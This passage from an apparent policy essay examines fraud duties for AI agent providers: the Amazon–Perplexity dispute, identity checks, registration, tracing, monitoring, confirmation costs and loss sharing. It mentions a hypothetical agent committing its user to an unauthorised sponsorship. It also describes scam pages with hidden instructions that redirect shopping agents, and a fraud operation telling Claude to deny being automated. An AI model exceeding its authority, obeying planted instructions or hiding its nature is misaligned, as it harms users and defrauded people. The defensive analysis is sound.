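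The appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the injunction on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). But under the August ruling, Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users, and it soon relied on those terms. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, on September 20. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

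Amazon says Meta's Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. If it does store them, a break-in at Meta could expose Amazon accounts. Meta says Muse can use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalized recommendations on its pages, but this is a commercial objection that has little to do with fraud. A shopper may want an agent because it ignores those recommendations.

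Users would lose some choice if every large shop refused agents. The Ninth Circuit said the injunction would "impair consumer choice", and civil-liberties groups had supported Perplexity. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

Blocking agents could also make inbound fraud worse. Suppose 1,000 online shops sell a camera and ten of them are fake. If 500 honest shops block agents and the fake ones don't, the share of fake shops among those an agent can use doubles from 1 to 2 percent.

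A rule that agents must identify themselves would avoid this problem only if honest shops then let them in. It would also help scammers recognize agents and show them a page with hidden instructions, while human visitors, including investigators, see an ordinary shop.

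## Which duties fit agent providers, and what they cost

Card networks, regulators and legislatures have already imposed most of the possible duties on other companies. The table compares the results, and its last row covers what AI companies do voluntarily.

| Case | Who bears the duty | What triggers it | What they can see | Who pays for the loss | Measured effect | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
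| Card networks | Issuers, acquirers, merchants | A disputed payment | The payment, without the conversation behind it | Often the side that skipped a safeguard | Counterfeit fraud fell 62 percent at US merchants, but the overall debit fraud rate rose | Declined purchases |
| Phone carriers | Every carrier that handles a call | A new customer, a call to sign, a trace request | Numbers and call volumes | The victim | Complaints fell by two-thirds, but robocalls didn't | Lawful calls blocked or marked as spam |
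| British banks | The victim's bank and the mule's bank | A victim's claim | Transfers | The two banks, half each | Losses about 21 percent lower in the first year | Delayed payments, closed accounts |
| Online platforms | Hosts and marketplaces | A report, in Europe and in US copyright law | Posts, advertisements, users' reports | Usually the victim | Advertiser checks cut scam advertisements by at most 29 percent in Meta's tests | Mistaken removals |
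| Sellers of tools | The seller | Knowing about the fraud, or having reason to know | What customers make, but often not how they use it | The victim, unless the seller knew | None measured | Useful features withdrawn from everyone |
| AI companies' own policing | Each company, by choice | An alert or a tip | Instructions and messages in plain language | The victim or a bank | Unknown | 42,000 Anthropic bans overturned in six months |

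The last column is the least certain because nobody has reliable counts of the legitimate purchases that card issuers decline or the legitimate transfers that British banks delay. Any ranking of these duties therefore depends partly on judgment.

### What the better rules have in common

The chip rule and the British refund rule have the best evidence, although none of it comes from a controlled comparison. Both make a company pay after an event that is easy to establish, such as a payment at a terminal without a chip reader or a transfer into a money mule's account. Neither rule requires proof of what the company knew, and the FCC doesn't need such proof to remove a carrier for ignoring trace requests. This matters because companies have a reason not to look for fraud if they are liable only when they know about it.

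Agent providers can see evidence of fraud that banks and carriers can't. A bank sees a £20,000 transfer, while the provider may have the instruction that told an agent to pose as the bank. But the provider often doesn't learn how a payment turned out. If its agent buys from a fake shop, the user may complain only to her bank. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) explains that the bank, in turn, may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. Banks should therefore tell the provider when a cardholder reports an agent's purchase as fraud, so that the provider can stop sending other users to the same shop.

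Identity checks miss some frauds. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) lists 20 kinds of fraud against agents that spend money. In six, the seller is who it claims to be, and it may deliver a real service but charge too much for it. A signed mandate and a vetted shop wouldn't prevent overcharging, but a provider that compared prices might.

Agent providers also don't share a network whose rules bind them all. Visa can bar a provider from paying with Visa cards, but it can't stop the provider's agent from making phone calls. A phone carrier can block those calls but not the agent's emails. Only a government could apply one set of duties to everything an agent does, and it would struggle to enforce them against someone who runs a downloaded model at home.

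### Identify customers

Identity checks suit outbound fraud, but even there they help most after the first victim complains. An investigator can then use them to find the user, and the provider can use them to stop that user from opening another account.

Calling services and agents that send messages in bulk need these checks most. If a provider let an unverified user's agent contact only 20 strangers a day, hardly any honest user would notice the limit. But a gang that wanted to phone 50,000 people in one day would need 2,500 accounts. It might open them with stolen cards and automated sign-ups, but the scheme would cost more and leave a pattern that software can detect.

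A company that supplies only the model should identify the providers that rent it, and each provider should identify its own users. Mao and colleagues propose a similar division for agents that hold money, in which whoever deploys an agent proves their identity when they deploy it, and the company running the infrastructure monitors for suspicious payments. Without such a division, a user might have to send her passport to several companies to get one agent. Small providers could buy identity checks from a specialist, or avoid needing them by keeping their agents under the contact limit.

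Privacy is a more serious objection than cost. *Private Again* (2026) argues that agents can restore shoppers' anonymity and so protect them from discrimination. A rule that identified every agent would remove that protection. The paper suggests that providers could instead keep records and release them only when a judge approves. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) proposes an identity system for China that would withhold the user's identity even from the company operating the agent. The government would verify who the user is, and investigators could learn her name only through a legal process.

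These designs answer the objection where it concerns shops, because a shop rarely needs a customer's name to decide whether to trust her agent. The Chinese design helps someone less if she fears the government more than she fears a company.

### Register and label agents

A duty to label AI agents suits fraud in which the agent calls or messages the victim. A retiree who is told that she is talking to an AI agent, not an employee of her bank, has a reason to hang up. The EU's AI Act already requires that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that this matters for people who receive an agent's emails, because they may not know that an AI wrote them.

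The user mustn't be able to switch the label off, because a fraudster would. The studio behind the fake dating apps told Claude never to admit that it was automated. The label would also make the agent less useful to honest users, because some restaurants and plumbers will hang up on a labeled agent. That drawback seems acceptable for calls to strangers, but it is harder to justify for an email that the user has read and approved.

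Registration could apply to agents or to the companies that provide them. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes eventually requiring every agent that acts in public to do so through an "A-corp", a legal entity run by AI systems and owned by identifiable people. An A-corp could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Its agents would carry digital certificates, and banks and shops would have to check them against a public registry. The registry could also record limits, so that a purchase above $10,000 would fail just as one above a card's credit limit does. The owner's name would normally stay hidden from the shop.

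This would help a bank that wants to know whether an agent may spend its owner's money. It would do less for the retirees, who can't check a registry when the phone rings, unless carriers had to check it for them. An A-corp's owner would also generally risk only what he had invested in it. Arbel and colleagues would let courts hold the owner liable for more than that when the A-corp conceals a fraud, but a court must first find the owner. They also suggest a lighter version covering only high-risk fields such as finance and health care.

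Registering individual agents has a more basic problem. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent facing sanctions could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company can start another. Some banned phone carriers have apparently done the same. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) cites research finding that many entries in an existing blockchain registry were placeholders, not working agents.

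Registering providers is more practical because there are far fewer of them. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on July 21, 2026, would do this, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Large platforms would have to provide access for agents, and providers would have to register with the FTC to use it. The FTC could remove a provider that broke its duties. The threat of removal would matter a great deal to a shopping service, but hardly at all to a calling service that never uses a large platform. A register of calling services would need support from phone carriers, which could refuse to connect unregistered services.

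*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that organizations should admit only agents whose registration names a responsible person or company. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from an economic model. In the model, providers invest too little in building useful agents if platforms can block any agent, and too little in safety if users can send in any agent, because other people bear part of the harm. The paper therefore favors a rule under which platforms must admit certified agents and may refuse the rest. Its simulations use illustrative numbers, so they show how the rule could work but not how much fraud it would prevent.

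Small providers could find registration hard. Warner's June 2026 draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, counts even someone who runs an agent only for himself as a provider. It would let the FTC accept registrations in which providers vouch for themselves, which keeps the burden low but lets fraudsters do the same. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* adds that the conditions the draft depends on, including privacy and security protections, aren't yet in place.

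"Know Your Agent" proposals ask for more than a name. Gong divides them into five checks, which for the $600 camera would be:

- **Identity:** who operates the agent, and who is legally behind it?
- **Capability:** which model and tools does it use?
- **Authority:** may it spend $600, and until when?
- **Provenance:** which instruction and which web pages led to this purchase?
- **Recourse:** who can stop the agent, and who handles a complaint?

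The identity check targets outbound fraud, while the checks on authority and provenance are more useful when someone deceives the agent. A bank could demand all five from a large provider. A small camera shop couldn't evaluate the answers, so a card network or certifier would have to evaluate them instead.

### Keep records and answer trace requests

Records help with every kind of loss, including agent error. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) observes that a dispute may depend on what the agent saw and accepted. A useful record would therefore include the user's instruction, the pages the agent relied on, any warnings it showed and the final order. Providers should keep it longer than the 120 days Visa requires. Six months would cover a late dispute and most of the exchange that follows.

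Warner's draft would require agents to keep real-time records of their actions and show them to the user on request. But it exempts records that the user has told the agent to delete, so a fraudster would start by ordering the agent to delete its records. Instead of erasing these records, a provider could keep a sealed copy for six months, hidden from its own staff. That would weaken honest users' right to erase their history, so sealed copies should perhaps cover only payments and messages to strangers.

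Zero data retention agreements with business customers create a similar conflict. The provider could let the business keep the records, as long as someone has them when an investigator asks.

A duty to answer trace requests suits outbound fraud, especially fraud through calling services. When investigators trace a call to an agent provider, the provider should have to identify the account within 24 hours, as a carrier must. A model supplier that receives the request should name the provider that rents its model. This duty would place little burden on honest users, because it affects only accounts that investigators have already linked to a suspicious call or message.

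A criminal could pose as an investigator to learn someone's name, and a real investigator could ask for too much. One recognized body should therefore send the requests, as the Industry Traceback Group does for phone calls, and each request should concern a particular call or message. Releasing the full transcript could require a court order. A small provider may receive only a few requests a year, so a 24-hour deadline would be a burden mainly on weekends, and an automated lookup would reduce that burden.

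Despite its limits, tracing offers investigators more help than any of the other duties, for the least cost to honest users.

### Act on reports

A duty to act on reports suits outbound fraud and providers of any size. The provider of the agent that poses as a bank should stop the account from contacting anyone new as soon as it receives a credible report, then investigate. It can leave the rest of the account open in the meantime. The same duty can also prevent inbound fraud. If a user or bank reports a shop with hidden instructions on its pages, the provider can block that shop for all its agents at once. A phone company or bank can't do this for people, who decide for themselves.

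False reports are the main danger. A business could report a competitor's agent, and an angry former partner could report someone's personal one. Australia's scam law, which protects good-faith suspensions for up to 28 days, is a reasonable model. But 28 days would be far too long for a person who runs a business through her agents. Two or three working days should be enough to read a transcript. The provider should tell the user what the complaint is about unless the police ask it not to.

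Lawmakers also need to specify what a provider or platform should cut off. Warner's draft would let a large platform refuse any agent that "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity". If "agent" means a whole product with a million users, almost every popular agent would soon meet that description. If it means one user's agent, the rule is much fairer, but the fraudster can open another account. The better approach is to cut off the account first and act against the provider only if it keeps ignoring reports.

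### Monitor for fraud

Monitoring can mean inspecting the web pages and messages that reach a provider's agents for planted instructions, or inspecting users' own requests for signs of fraud. Inspecting web pages protects users from inbound fraud and intrudes little on their privacy, because the agent has to read the pages anyway. Every company that sells an agent able to spend money should have to do it. A small company could rent the tools or choose a model that resists planted instructions.

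Providers need to do more than buy a security scanner. Srivastava and Paul tried a widely used one on four kinds of fraud that an agent's reasoning can reveal. It detected none of them, though it caught an ordinary attempt to talk a model out of its rules. Both researchers work for Gordon AI and have released their own detectors, so they had an interest in the result. A regulator should still require providers to test whether their defenses work and to publish the results. Few do so now. An index of 30 agent products, cited in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, found that fewer than 20 percent of developers disclose formal safety policies and fewer than 10 percent report outside safety evaluations.

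Inspecting users' requests is harder to justify as a general duty. When fraudsters are rare, nearly all alerts concern honest people, and the provider has to read private instructions to produce them. But false alerts would do less harm if they only slowed the agent's messages to strangers.

That answer is good enough for calling services and bulk messaging, where a few hours' delay could protect several people's savings. It is less convincing for a consumer agent that mostly shops and manages a calendar, where the provider could search only accounts linked to an outside report. Model suppliers often can't tell who the end user is, so they should look for patterns across a provider's traffic and pass on their suspicions.

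### The cost of a 20-second confirmation

Suppose a provider's agents make one million purchases at an average of $80, and 0.2 percent are fraudulent. Users lose $160,000. If the provider asked buyers to confirm each purchase, and this stopped 60 percent of the fraud, users would save $96,000. But at 20 seconds each, the confirmations would take buyers about 5,556 hours. At $20 an hour, that time is worth about $111,000, which is more than the step would save.

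Now suppose the provider can identify the riskiest tenth of purchases, which contain 80 percent of the fraud.

| | Confirm everything | Confirm only the riskiest tenth | Extra effect of confirming the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmations | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Fraud prevented | $96,000 | $76,800 | $19,200 |
| Cost of buyers' time | $111,000 | $11,000 | $100,000 |
| Net benefit | –$15,000 | $66,000 | –$81,000 |

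Each confirmation costs the buyer about 11 cents in time. If *p* is the probability that a purchase is fraudulent, confirmation prevents an average loss of 0.6 × $80 × *p*, or $48*p*, so it is worthwhile only when *p* exceeds 0.23 percent. The fraud rate is 1.6 percent in the riskiest tenth of purchases and 0.04 percent in the rest.

Whether the provider chooses the better option depends on who bears the losses. Suppose each confirmation also costs the provider one cent, because a few buyers give up. A provider that bears none of the fraud losses would have little reason to confirm even the riskiest tenth of purchases, since it would lose $1,000 and gain nothing. A provider that bears all of them would confirm too many purchases. Confirming the other 900,000 would cost it $9,000 and save it $19,200, but would take up $100,000 worth of its customers' time.

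A provider that bears 40 percent of the losses would save $30,720 by confirming the riskiest tenth of purchases, at a cost of $1,000. Confirming the rest would save it another $7,680 but cost $9,000, so it would confirm only the riskiest tenth, which is the best result in this example. Any share between about 1.3 and 47 percent would lead to the same result.

Those limits come from invented numbers, so they shouldn't guide a real rule. If impatient customers quickly switched to another agent, the provider would already take their time into account, and full liability would do less harm. A 60 percent success rate is also optimistic when the whole shop is fake.

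A provider that bears no losses may still add confirmation steps to shift responsibility to the user. Coyle (2026) explains in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* that under British law, a consumer who authenticates a payment is ordinarily bound by it, even if an AI system chose the goods. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) criticizes this pattern, which exposes the person who approves the last step to liability but not the designer of the part that caused the error.

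A confirmation should therefore protect the provider only if it gives the user a real chance to notice the problem. *Acting with AI* (2026) applies this test to a hypothetical case in which a user told his agent to arrange meetings at Davos and it committed him to a five-figure sponsorship. The main evidence would be the log of what the agent did and what it showed him before it made the commitment.

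Several proposals would limit confirmations to the cases that matter most. Gong would require them for new sellers, unusual amounts and changes to an agent's permissions. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) would require consent only for certain high-stakes actions or in sensitive fields such as financial services. The decision to ask for confirmation could depend on the risk of fraud as well as the price. For example, an $80 order from a two-day-old shop may need confirmation more than a $600 order from a shop the user has used for years.

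### Share losses

*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) proposes deciding in advance who pays when an agent misuses its authority, for instance based on who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. It cites the chip rule as a precedent. Wagman doubts that AI companies, payment companies and shopping platforms will agree on such a rule by themselves, because each would prefer the loss to fall on someone else.

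At present, rules that predate AI agents tend to determine who bears the loss. When a credit cardholder disputes an agent's purchase, the merchant bears the loss in practice, according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). To win the dispute, the merchant must show that the buyer authorized the payment, and Davis Wright Tremaine asks in *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) how it can do that when an agent started the payment. Coyle expects losses in Britain to fall on users and payment firms rather than on the companies that design the agents.

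Loss sharing suits inbound fraud best. A workable version would list a few safeguards, such as testing agents against planted instructions, confirming risky purchases and keeping the records described above. A provider that skipped one would bear a fixed share of any loss that the safeguard was meant to prevent. The bank that vetted a fake shop would still bear its share of the loss.

For outbound fraud, a provider should contribute only if it ignored a credible report or failed to make a required identity check. The EU's planned payment rules take a similar approach to platforms that ignore reports of fraudulent content.

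Providers will object that they can't afford to cover a share of fraud losses while they earn nothing from each purchase, but they could add the cost to their price. In the confirmation example, $83,200 of fraud remains after the targeted step. A 40 percent share of that is $33,280, or just over three cents per purchase.

Small firms have a stronger case, because one successful attack could hit all their users in the same week. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests requiring capital or insurance for agents, and an insurer would have its own reason to check a small provider's defenses. But insurers have little experience with agent fraud and may charge too much at first. A legislature could cap what a small provider owes, or let its model supplier cover the risk by contract.

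A model supplier shouldn't automatically share the loss. If the supplier falsely told providers that the model resists planted instructions, the provider should be able to recover the loss from the supplier. If the provider ignored the supplier's warnings, the provider should pay.

### Reimburse victims in full

Agent providers should repay a loss in full when nobody else could reasonably have prevented it. The clearest case is an agent that spends $900 after its user set a limit of $600. The record is proof of the agent's error, and the user had already taken the obvious precaution. American Express has promised to protect cardholders against mistakes by registered agents, so at least one company thinks it can afford something similar.

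How much the provider should repay is harder to decide when someone has planted instructions for the agent on an honest shop's page. The provider is usually the only company able to stop the attack, which favors making it repay the full loss. But a provider that must repay everything may ask users for too many confirmations or block its agent from small shops. A cap on repayment per user would reduce this risk, as would a legal defense for providers that had recently passed an independent test.

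Full repayment is a poor rule for outbound fraud. If a provider can't tell fraudsters from other new customers, it may refuse them all. Calling services would be the first to do this, because a single scam call can leave them owing a victim her life savings. The provider's agent did the persuading, and the victim never chose to deal with it. That is a good reason for strict duties to check, trace and cut off accounts, backed by penalties, but it doesn't help the provider recognize a fraudster who has just signed up.

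The victim's bank could refund her first and then claim the provider's share, as British banks already do with each other. Britain's rules don't clearly cover someone whose agent was deceived while she was doing something else, and RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* asks who should bear the loss then. The Financial Conduct Authority is planning a framework that covers agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

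### Duties of loyalty

Some proposals would make providers fiduciaries, who must put their users' interests first. Genasci Smith and colleagues list four obligations: providers would disclose commercial ties that could influence an agent, avoid steering users toward their own products against the users' interests, use the data they collect only for the task unless the user agrees otherwise, and get consent for certain high-stakes actions.

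The first three obligations address a different problem from downstream fraud. They would apply to a travel agent that books an expensive hotel because its owner is a partner, but an honest agent tricked by a fake hotel would violate none of them.

The AI AGENT Act would also require the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person. An agent that follows hidden text on a web page would probably fall short of that standard. The provider couldn't use its terms of service to avoid the duty, and the FTC could seek penalties for each affected user. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't specify how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should divide the loss when an agent acts without authorization. The bill was still in committee when the firm reviewed it, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

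A duty of loyalty does little for victims of outbound fraud, because the provider owes it to its user, who in that case is the fraudster. The law could add an exception, just as a lawyer's duty of loyalty doesn't extend to helping a client commit a crime. Victims would still need rules that protect people outside the relationship between provider and user.

Genasci Smith and colleagues also want companies to report serious incidents to the FTC, including unauthorized actions and financial damage, with faster deadlines for worse cases. This would burden honest users very little and begin to fill the gap in official fraud statistics. The proposal mostly concerns harm to an agent's own user, so Congress would need to require reports of fraud against other people as well.
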